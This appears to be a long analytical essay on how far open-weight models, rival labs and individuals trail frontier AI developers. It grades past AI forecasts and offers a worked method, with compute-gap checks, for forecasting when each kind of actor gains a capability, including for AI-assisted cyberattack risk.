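OpenAI's recent progress doesn't look like diminishing returns either. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that this loss fell by about 0.02 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.16 a year since. The trend doesn't show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods. If OpenAI has found methods that it can keep secret, followers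 won't benefit from them, and OpenAI's lead could widen for some time.

### Could a little-watched actor get there first?

To overtake the leaders, a small developer would need an idea that works without much compute, and would have to use it before the leaders copied it. Publishing nothing might delay the copying. But the leaders have a growing advantage, because they can run more copies of the best models to speed up their research.

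Very small models have beaten much larger ones on narrow tests. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters. It attempts ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The model produces an answer, then repeatedly passes that answer and its intermediate results through the same two-layer network, revising the answer each time. It scored 45% on the first version of the test and 8% on the harder second version, compared with 37% and 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

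This took remarkably little compute, but it wasn't a first. An experimental version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 76% on the first version of the test in December 2024. About two months after the tiny model came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored over 50% on the second version. The tiny model can't read a sentence or write a program, and it trained on many altered copies of the puzzles, including the example grids from the test puzzles. A similar model for a dangerous speciality could still matter, and it would be easy to overlook because its training compute would be far below any threshold that regulators use.

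A group without a data centre could instead pool chips over the internet. Ordinary training synchronises every chip after each step, and home or office connections are too slow for that. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the changes are averaged across sites. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach with chips on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. It performed about as well as the smaller versions of Meta's Llama 2, which were by then 16 months old.

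INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² FLOP to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released four months earlier, took about 630 times as much. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a group that stayed at INTELLECT-1's scale would need almost six years to make up the difference. Pooling chips mostly helps groups that already have access to many chips in different places, but it would also make a large training run harder for a government to spot.

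Running a strong model is much easier than training one. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson estimate that the size of model a user can effectively run on a fixed budget grows about ninefold a year. Larger models are also trained on more data, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. Someone who downloads a model gets the benefit of that training without paying for it.

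In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming graphics card, costing about $2,500, matched the best models overall from six to twelve months earlier. Small models may be more heavily tuned for benchmarks, so the real lag is probably somewhat longer. Millions of people can therefore run roughly last year's best model at home, where no developer can monitor its use. Home users still depend on large companies such as Alibaba, Google and OpenAI, which train most of these models, often by distilling bigger ones. If those companies stopped releasing them, home users would soon fall behind.

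## Where have past AI forecasts gone wrong?

Past forecasts have misjudged both when frontier capabilities would arrive and how far followers would trail behind. The best-known forecasts from 2020 and 2022 predicted that frontier capabilities would arrive later than they did, and left out followers. Some later forecasts predicted that open-weight models would keep falling further behind the leaders, and others that they would catch up, but neither has happened so far.

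The table gives a rough verdict on each forecast as of December 2026. A dash means that the forecast didn't cover the point.

| Forecast | Frontier date | Lag | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (2020) | Too late | – | – |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (2022) | Too late | – | – |
| Leaked Google memo (2023) | – | Too short | Expected hobbyists, but large companies did most of the catching up |
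| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Roughly right so far | Too long | Expected open models to fade |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Somewhat too early | Too long for American rivals, about right for China | Expected a single Chinese project and left out open models |
| Trend line for open-weight models (2026) | – | Too short | – |

### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors estimates when someone could afford to train an AI as capable as a human, by comparing the compute the training run would need with the compute likely to be available each year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews how the calculation held up.

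Nobody knew how much compute was needed, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, the anchors of the title. Some started from the computing a human brain does, and differed in whether the AI would have to learn tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. Another counted the computing done by all animal brains over evolution. The highest and lowest guesses largely cancel out, and using only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result.

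For the compute available, Cotra multiplied three growth rates:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in FLOP per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

The resulting forecast centred on the 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson were both close on spending and chip prices, but they assumed efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, effective compute was forecast to grow 3.6-fold a year but actually grew 10.7-fold.

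Astral Codex Ten puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it would take almost 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year but less than 12 at 10.7-fold, so a forecaster starting in 2020 would get 2042 with the slower rate and 2032 with the faster one. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030.

The 30% came mainly from a single paper on image classifiers. It compared six models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model, had halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate to 30% because many researchers had worked directly on that benchmark, and nobody could yet work directly on reducing the compute needed to train human-level AI. The argument was reasonable, but Cotra should have raised the rate, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task and later research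 found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Even without the adjustment, the same twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 18 years.

Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist responded at the time that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the forecast was overconfident because Cotra had treated the key rates as fixed. Cotra had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

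This was an error about the frontier date and how fast AI progresses in general. Most of the progress that Cotra underestimated took place at leading laboratories. Strictly speaking, nobody can grade the 2050s date yet, because people still disagree about what would count as human-level AI, but Crox could check the inputs after five years.

Bio Anchors contains no forecast about followers, but its figure for efficiency gains would have misled anyone who used it to make one. At 30% a year, better methods alone take almost nine years to make up for a tenfold shortfall in compute, compared with about two years at 200% a year.

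### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses. Both groups thought that what happened in AI was unlikely:

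| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Their median forecasts for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 were $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists, but the actual cost was $7.50.

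Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule of extending the current trend. Even the median of everyone's forecasts didn't clearly beat that rule. This is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. Still, the result is some evidence for trend lines like METR's, at least for the frontier.

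All four AI questions were about the best result any AI would achieve. Nobody had to forecast how soon outsiders would follow. In the case of the Olympiad, two researchers using public models did so in less than three months.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The essays are best known for forecasting human-level AI by 2027 and a race between the United States and China, but they also make a clear forecast about followers. Aschenbrenner argued that nearly all important algorithmic progress now happened inside the leading laboratories, which had stopped publishing it, so readers should expect "far more divergence ahead" between laboratories, between countries, and between closed and open models. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”...*, a critique of scenarios that ignore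 or play down open models, quotes this passage.

Aschenbrenner seemed to be right for the first six months, as the lag of open-weight models rose to almost ten months by December 2024, but then DeepSeek released R1. The lag has averaged four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026).

*How did Leo do?* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post evaluating Aschenbrenner's essays, prompted one reader to build a running scorecard. Two years after the essays came out, the reader rated three of his main predictions as on track, all about the frontier: growth in capability, the pace of scaling and the amount of investment. Two more, including human-level AI by 2027, were still open. Only his prediction that open models would fade was marked wrong, because models from DeepSeek and Alibaba were three to six months behind the frontier.

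One objection to that verdict is that the best models are still proprietary. On the private tests in *How far behind are open models?*, open models lagged closed ones by eight to ten months. The scorecard's maker has also wondered whether "right mechanism, wrong conclusion" would be fairer, since the laboratories did become more secretive and followers may have kept up partly by distilling the laboratories' models.

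The best models are closed today, but they already were in June 2024, so this hardly counts as a successful prediction. Aschenbrenner predicted that the gap would widen, and it didn't. The error also weakens the essays' advice that laboratories should lock down their weights and research secrets, because doing so is less useful if rivals can reach the same capability within months by other means.

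Readers of the evaluation disagreed over what the essays got right about China. One saw no sign of the predicted arms race and suggested that Chinese companies had not stolen weights, because distillation was cheaper and easier. Another replied that Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, even allowing for distillation, though without the huge state-backed push for computing power that an arms race would involve. The evaluator doubted that any espionage would be public by now.

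### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as it automates its own research. The scenario gives dates for many of its numbers, so people can check it in unusual detail.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. It compared each quantity's growth with the pace in the scenario, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. The average across categories was about 65%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gave 75%, because seven of them concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. The group also found that AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario predicted, mainly because it had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025.

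By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. At 75%, a leading company would be able to replace its human programmers with AI in mid-2027.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, rated 27 of 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario as confirmed, ahead or on track in April 2026, four as behind, 13 as only beginning to emerge and nine as not yet testable. The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench, a programming test, was clearly too high. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. Forecasters at FutureSearch (2026), who had studied the scenario before publication and expected slower progress, said a year later that they were revising their forecasts.

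*AI 2027* therefore expected frontier progress somewhat too soon, but was much closer than Bio Anchors or the tournament. Its forecasts about followers have a more mixed record.

AI 2027 puts other leading companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, its fictional leading company, in late 2025. The AI Futures Project later judged that the real gap between the top American companies was zero to two months. In the scenario, OpenBrain pulls ahead because its own AI accelerates its research. That acceleration has been among the slowest parts of the scenario to arrive in reality, which may be why the real companies are still so close together.

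The forecast for China has held up better. In the scenario, China's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's best by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project called this basically right in August. It cited the four-month lag on the ECI but suspected the true gap was longer, because no Chinese model seemed to match Claude Mythos Preview. By September, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks. A stricter comparison is impossible, because "OpenBrain's best" presumably includes models it hasn't released.

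China stayed within about six months, but not in the way the scenario described. In the scenario, the government merges the country's AI projects, which keep falling behind until China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027. The AI Futures Project has seen no sign of such a merger, and several Chinese companies now compete with each other. *Reevaluating AI 2027* credits distillation with narrowing the gap, and notes that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on some benchmarks as Claude Opus 4.7, released in April.

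The theft itself is still two months away, so nobody can grade it yet, and it might stay secret even if it happened.

*AI 2027* says almost nothing about open-weight models. According to a critique of such scenarios, the term "open source" appears once, as something activists talk about. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, replied that space had been short. He thought that a minor laboratory might release an open equivalent of the scenario's February 2027 model in 2028, but that it would hardly matter because far stronger AI systems would by then be able to catch terrorists who misused it. He stressed that this view was tentative.

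For hacking, 2028 already looks much too late. In the scenario, Agent-2 reaches a very high level of hacking skill in early 2027. *AI 2027 Tracker* counts Mythos Preview as having reached that level about a year early, in April 2026. GLM-5.3, a downloadable model with comparable hacking skills, followed about five months later, still months before the first such model exists in the scenario. The stronger AI systems that were supposed to contain the danger don't exist yet. However, the comparison covers only hacking, and Agent-2 is also meant to be an excellent AI researcher.

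### "We have no moat"

Some forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected followers to catch up too soon. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, May 2023) reproduced a leaked memo that Google employees had shared thousands of times. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a Google employee. Sernau argued that while Google and OpenAI were watching each other, open-source developers had been "quietly eating our lunch".

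Two months earlier, someone had leaked Meta's LLaMA. Hobbyists and students were soon running it on a laptop and improving it with low-rank fine-tuning for about $100 each time. Sernau's main examples were small chatbots trained partly on conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna, which cost $300 to train, supposedly matched Google's Bard, but GPT-4 was the judge and Sernau called the method suspect. In a test of Koala, another of these chatbots, people either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time.

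Sernau concluded from this that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that small models that people could improve quickly would beat giant ones in the long run. He also predicted that open alternatives would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed course.

Sernau's memo overstated how close the followers were. Later research showed that models trained on ChatGPT's answers mostly copied its style. Meta's Llama 2, released that summer, scored 39.9 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite of benchmarks, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. GPT-4 was already on sale when Sernau wrote the memo, and no open-weight model matched it until July 2024.

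Cheap alternatives have evidently not stopped customers from paying for the best models. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. Open models have also found many users. Fireworks, a company that hosts them, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that went through OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

Sernau also misjudged who would catch up. The memo credits ordinary people with laptops, working on models of about 13 billion parameters. Since then, well-funded companies such as Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have done most of the catching up, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as Vicuna. Sernau named Meta as the one clear winner, but by December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and the best American one came from Amazon.

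Parts of the memo have aged well. Sernau warned that secrets would leak as researchers changed jobs, and argued that repeatedly improving a finished model could be better than training a new one. Moonshot and Z.ai both made large gains in 2026 on base models they already had. But the memo gave too little weight to the leading laboratories' ability to do the same.

SemiAnalysis, which published the memo, disagreed with it from the start. The memo's central prediction also has no deadline beyond "eventually", so a defender could still say that open models will one day eclipse closed models.

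### A date for parity

In mid-2026 a chart circulating on Twitter showed that the lag of open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended a straight line through the data and found that the lag would reach zero on that date, about six months later.

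Dborin didn't take this very seriously and repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks. The average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. Coding explained much of the difference between the two analyses, because the lag there had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most other benchmarks it had grown slightly.

No open-weight model had reached the frontier by 3 December. According to Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on that date, measured on a different Artificial Analysis index from the one in the chart. On the chart's index, the best closed models led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 11 or 12 points. The forecast was therefore wrong about the lag, as Dborin's own check had suggested.

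Extending a straight line was a poor choice for this question because, once the line crosses zero, it puts followers ahead of the leaders by a little more each month. Followers catch up largely by learning from the leaders, which gets harder as there is less left to learn. Cloutier and colleagues found that the lag halves with each era, a pattern that avoids this problem because the lag never reaches zero. If the pattern continued, which is doubtful, open-weight models would take about 2.4 months to match the first model of the next era.

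The date was useful all the same. Anyone could check the forecast on 3 December and see that it had failed.

### Lambert's bets

Nathan Lambert has long expected open models to fall behind. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert called it surprising that the leading closed models had not pulled further ahead, especially since the second half of 2025, given how much more compute their developers had for training and research. In February, Lambert forecast that the gap would stay between six and nine months. That was too long by Raschka's measure, but about right for hacking, where GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October.

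Lambert still expects the leading American laboratories to draw clearly ahead, partly because products such as Claude Code and Codex give them a stream of real tasks and feedback to train on, which followers with fewer users lack. Another reason is that Lambert expects Chinese developers of open models to have trouble raising funds, possibly before the end of 2026, with the effects showing up in their models three to nine months later. Lambert does not expect tighter rules on distillation to be decisive.

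These bets state a cause, an effect and the delay between them, so readers can test each step. If funding dried up in December 2026, the gap should start to widen between March and September 2027. A three-month lag today is therefore little evidence for or against Lambert's view. Lambert doesn't say how large a gap would count as drawing clearly ahead, though, so people could later disagree about whether it happened.

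### Few forecasts, vague thresholds

Explicit forecasts about followers are rare. The *State of AI Report* makes about ten predictions a year and grades them the following year. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, only two are clearly about a follower matching or overtaking a leader in AI capability.

State of AI Report counts as correct two forecasts that could have failed with stricter wording. In 2024 it forecast that an open alternative would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests. R1 did so within months, but still trailed o1-preview on broader tests. In 2025 it forecast that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on a major leaderboard. Kimi K3 reached first place for web development on Arena, where users vote on models' work, though the report acknowledges that this lead was on only one kind of task.

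State of AI Report (2026) lists among its missed forecasts some that had "the right trend and the wrong protagonist", such as a prediction that Apple's research would drive the spread of AI on personal devices. A forecaster who writes "a Chinese laboratory" or "an open model" instead of naming a developer avoids this error, but gives less information about whom to watch.

Sentinel, a group of forecasters who monitor global risks, has made two of the most useful forecasts about followers. In April 2026 its forecasters estimated when an open-source AI would match the capabilities of Mythos Preview. Their average answer was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from 17 May 2026 to 29 May 2028. Later they gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach Claude Fable's level, defined as an ECI score of at least 160, by March 2027.

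A reader asked whether the forecasters had become more pessimistic between the two answers. One of them thought the answers were consistent, and added that a chip shortage could stop Chinese companies from keeping to the trend. The answers are hard to compare because open models and Chinese models only partly overlap, and an average date is different from the probability of meeting a deadline.

Whether the April forecast has already come true depends on what "Mythos-level" means. GLM-5.3 came very close to Mythos in skill at building attacks about three months before the forecast's average date, but no one seems to have shown that an open model is as good as Mythos at everything.

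"Fable-level" would have been just as ambiguous without a number. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite, which would make it Fable-level as early as July 2026. But the same researchers preferred Fable for their daily work, and K3's score on ExploitBench was less than half that of the leading American models.

Sentinel avoided most of this by giving an ECI score. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the frontier at 161 in August 2026, so a Chinese model four months behind would reach 160 in about December, well before the deadline. Even this threshold isn't completely fixed, because the ECI scale seems to have shifted before. If a Chinese model scores 159 or 161 next March, whether it counts as reaching 160 could depend on which version of the index Sentinel uses.

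## How can a forecast take followers into account?

A forecaster can estimate when the leader will reach a capability, then add each kind of actor's lag to get a separate date for that actor. The forecast can allow separately for a sudden jump through theft or an unexpected open release. Measured lags are the best starting point because they already reflect whatever followers gained from distillation, copied methods and scaffolds.

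### A worked example

Suppose a government wants to know who will have an AI that can complete a month-long software project in half its attempts, and who will be able to use it outside its developer's control. Paying customers could use the leader's model as soon as it went on sale, but they don't count because the developer could monitor them and cut them off. The inputs in this example are invented, although the lags are close to measured ones.

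1. The leader's date is equally likely to be 6, 12, 18 or 30 months from now.
2. A well-funded rival follows 2, 4 or 8 months later. A small company can't train such a model, so it waits 4, 8 or 12 months for someone to publish the weights of one. An individual with a single gaming card waits 8, 12 or 18 months for a version small enough to run at home. Each actor's three lags are equally likely.
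3. Once the leader's model exists, the rival and the small company each have a 10% chance per year of getting it early, the rival mainly by theft and the small company through a leak or an unexpected open release. The individual has no such chance, because the model wouldn't fit on one machine.

If the leader gets there in month F, then for any later month T

P(actor has it by T) = 1 − P(L > T − F) · (1 − j)^((T − F)/12)

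where L is the actor's lag in months and j is the yearly chance of a jump. The forecaster works this out for each possible F and averages the results.

The small company's chance of having the capability in month 24 depends on when the leader reached it. If the leader reached it in month 6 or 12, even the longest lag is over, so the chance is 100%. If the leader reached it in month 18, six months have passed. There is a two-thirds chance that the lag is longer than six months and a 95% chance that no jump has happened, so the company's chance is 1 − (2/3 × 0.95), or 37%. If the leader won't reach it until month 30, the chance is zero. The average over the four possible months is 59%.

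| Actor | By month 12 | By month 24 | By month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Well-funded rival | 17% | 67% | 92% |
| Small company | 9% | 59% | 84% |
| Individual with one machine | 0% | 42% | 75% |
| Small company, if followers stop publishing weights | 1% | 7% | 15% |

The possibility of a jump adds less than one percentage point to the rival's figures and to the small company's ordinary ones, because both soon catch up anyway. It matters much more in the last row, where a leak or a surprise release is the company's only way to get the model.

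Every actor's date depends on the same leader's date, so a forecaster who draws a separate F for each actor will get the gaps between their dates wrong. If the leader reaches the capability in month 12, the small company will have it between months 16 and 24, or sooner if there is a jump, and its chance of having it by month 24 rises from 59% to 100%. A government that needs a year to prepare has to start before the leader reaches the capability.

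The forecast also needs a rough estimate of how many followers of each kind there are. There may be a dozen well-funded rivals, thousands of small companies and millions of people with a graphics card good enough to run the model. A regulator might worry more about a 42% chance that millions of people can run the model than about a 67% chance that a dozen companies can.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might have exposed the input that ruined Bio Anchors. In this example, doubling the small company's lags cuts its probability from 59% to 29%, and delaying all the leader's dates by six months cuts it to 34%. Doubling the chance of a jump only raises it to 60%. The biggest change, to 7%, comes from assuming that followers stop publishing weights, and a handful of companies will decide whether that happens.

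The calculation assumes that the lag doesn't depend on how soon the leader arrives. But if the leader arrives early because AI is speeding up its research, followers without equally good AI may take longer than usual to catch up.

### Checking a lag against the compute gap

By the Epoch AI figures that Crox used to check Bio Anchors, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is log 10 / log 10.7 years behind, or about 12 months. The conversion also works in reverse:

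effective shortfall = 10.7^(lag in months / 12)

A lag of four months, Epoch AI's recent average for open-weight models, implies a shortfall by a factor of about 2.2. The eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro implies a factor of about 4.9. If these developers have a tenth of the leaders' compute, copying and efficiency together make that compute go roughly 4.5 times as far with a four-month lag, and twice as far with an eight-month lag.

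Estimating a follower's lag by combining the effects of separate pathways easily gives nonsense. Suppose distillation multiplies a follower's effective compute by three, copied methods by two, and enhancements to the finished model by five. Together they multiply it by 30, which would put a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute more than five months ahead of the leader.

Combining the three figures would overstate the follower's gain on the leader, even though each could be right on its own. The leader can enhance its models too, so most of the fivefold gain from enhancements cancels out. The other two gains overlap, because a follower that has learned to reason from a teacher's worked solutions gains less from copying the method that produced them. Adding a yearly gain for better algorithms would count that progress twice, because the 10.7 already includes a threefold yearly gain.

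Subtracting the effect of distillation from a measured lag also counts it twice, because the lag already reflects any distillation that took place. At this growth rate, a threefold saving equals about 5.6 months of growth, which is more than the entire four-month lag. The forecast should adjust only for changes from the present level of distillation. If a crackdown ended a threefold saving, the shortfall would rise from 2.2 to 6.6 times, and the lag would rise from four months to between nine and ten.

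This is only a rough check. The tenfold gap is in companies' total spending on compute, but a follower can put a larger share of its budget into one training run. Epoch AI didn't have enough data to track total budgets over time. Training compute is an imperfect substitute, because the best model isn't always the one trained with the most compute. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3, Grok 4 and the Chinese model Doubao Pro are inefficient for their size.

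Test scores can't be converted precisely into effective compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, yet had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A follower that learned that technique could raise its score by many points without a larger base model, as DeepSeek did with R1.

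The growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that methods improve tenfold a year across all stages of training. If compute for the largest runs also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 50-fold, and an eight-month lag implies a shortfall in effective compute of almost 14 times. Followers would then be doing worse than their compute alone would predict, and the estimated benefit of copying would be negative.

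Growth rates also change over time, but a change that appears on one test may not appear on another. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but a single straight line fitted an index built from WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for.

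### The same lag can hide a larger gap

The recent rise in ECI scores suggests that followers can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, the loss after a model's initial training, gives an idea of how large this effect could be.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss. For each token in a test text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, then averages the results. If a model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, its loss on them would be (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

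Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as the earlier rate of 0.022 a year. A follower that stayed four months behind on this measure would therefore have gone from trailing by about 0.007 to trailing by about 0.052. At the old pace, OpenAI would have taken more than two years to improve by 0.052.

The gap in what models can do has probably grown by much less. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-5.2 is much more capable, so loss missed a great deal of progress in that period, and a steep fall in loss may now exaggerate progress.

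METR sees no matching break in the ECI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. METR said its note was less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research. If the ECI trend hasn't changed, part of the recent jump in ECI scores could come from a change in the scale, and a three-month lag may correspond to a smaller gap than the 7 points calculated from those scores.

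The record has weaknesses. OpenAI's sample of its own code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the older part of the curve. Mowshowitz thinks the shape could be an artefact but doubts it.

A forecaster also has to decide whether the speed-up will last. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that it could be a one-off. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research to much larger runs. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The model's timing fits the date of the break well.

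If gw is right, the leader's advantage will widen once, and followers can make up the difference when they make similar runs. But Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI could help produce a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. In that case, each month of lag could continue to represent a larger gap. Fewer than ten months of data are not enough to settle this, so a forecast should include both cases.

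OpenAI could make its record much more useful for forecasting followers by testing open-weight base models on the same private code and publishing the results. It would have to measure loss per character, since developers divide text into tokens differently. Pachocki already wants perplexity to become a measure for comparing developers.

### When the follower's date matters more

For misuse that needs only a fixed level of ability, the most important date is when a good enough model becomes cheap and available to the people who would misuse it.

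In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used frameworks such as Artex, software that lets AI agents probe a network on their own. Security teams had built such tools for authorised mock attacks. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex.

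None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were "new or novel", and the NCSC said good basic security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI agents searched faster and more thoroughly than people, at little cost. The agency attributed the lower cost largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

A forecaster who watched only for AI that could invent new kinds of attack would have missed this rise. So might one who tracked open-weight models but ignored scaffolds, since attackers needed both. For this kind of harm, the forecast needs another term:

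date of harm = frontier date + lag + time to adopt

The time to adopt, which covers building the software, sharing it and learning to use it, can be substantial. In early November, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* reported that AI was finding vulnerabilities at a rapidly rising rate, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

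The NCSC also mentions resellers. Attackers who buy stolen or resold access to a closed model don't have to wait for a follower to match it. If these attackers account for most of the rise, an open-weight lag would be the wrong figure to use, and restricting open models would do little to stop the attacks.

A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned about a different danger. Two AI models had just solved UK AISI's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A forecast can add the open-weight lag to the date of that result to estimate roughly when followers will match it. In 2026, testers estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking. If that lag holds, an open-weight model should solve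 the same test between April and July 2027, and defenders should plan for attackers to have one.

### When the leader's date matters more

The date when the leading lab reaches a capability matters most when getting there first makes later progress faster. AI that automates AI research is the clearest example. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes how a more capable AI does more research, which increases the total research effort and leads to a still more capable AI. Davidson read METR's November report on Anthropic as strong evidence that full automation is closer than expected, and as moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate even without more compute.

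Suppose a leader automates its research and from then on progresses three times as fast. A follower six months behind reaches the same point six months later. By then, the leader has made progress that would have taken 18 months at the old pace. The lag is still six months, but the difference in ability has tripled. A government learns much less from knowing whether the follower will automate its research in July or September than from knowing when the leader did.

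How far the leader could pull away depends partly on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A follower with the leader's AI researchers but a tenth of its research compute would progress at about 35% of the leader's pace (0.1^0.45). So even a rival that stole the leader's AI would fall behind again with so little compute. Tadepalli uses the same model of research progress to challenge METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research. After accounting for Anthropic's growing research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

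The blogger Nostalgebraist doubts the loop for another reason. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he suggests that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may be the same one OpenAI had in 2024, when it began training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's about a year before Anthropic's. If the two speed-ups were the same, they came from a technique that can spread, and other followers may get it too. A forecaster can test this by watching whether Chinese developers' rate of progress doubles without AI researchers as good as Anthropic's.

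Even here, some decisions depend on when followers will catch up. For example, a leader that wants to pause after automating its research needs to know how soon another developer will automate its own.

### What could change the lag

A measured lag between leaders and followers reflects the chips, rules and business decisions of the past year. Some likely changes in these conditions would affect when a strong follower catches up, while others would mostly affect who gets access to the resulting model.

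| Change | Well-funded followers catch up | Access for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls | Later, unless they smuggle, rent or make enough chips | Later, if open-weight developers have fewer chips |
| Leaders withhold their best models | Probably later, with less to distil | Depends on followers or a leak |
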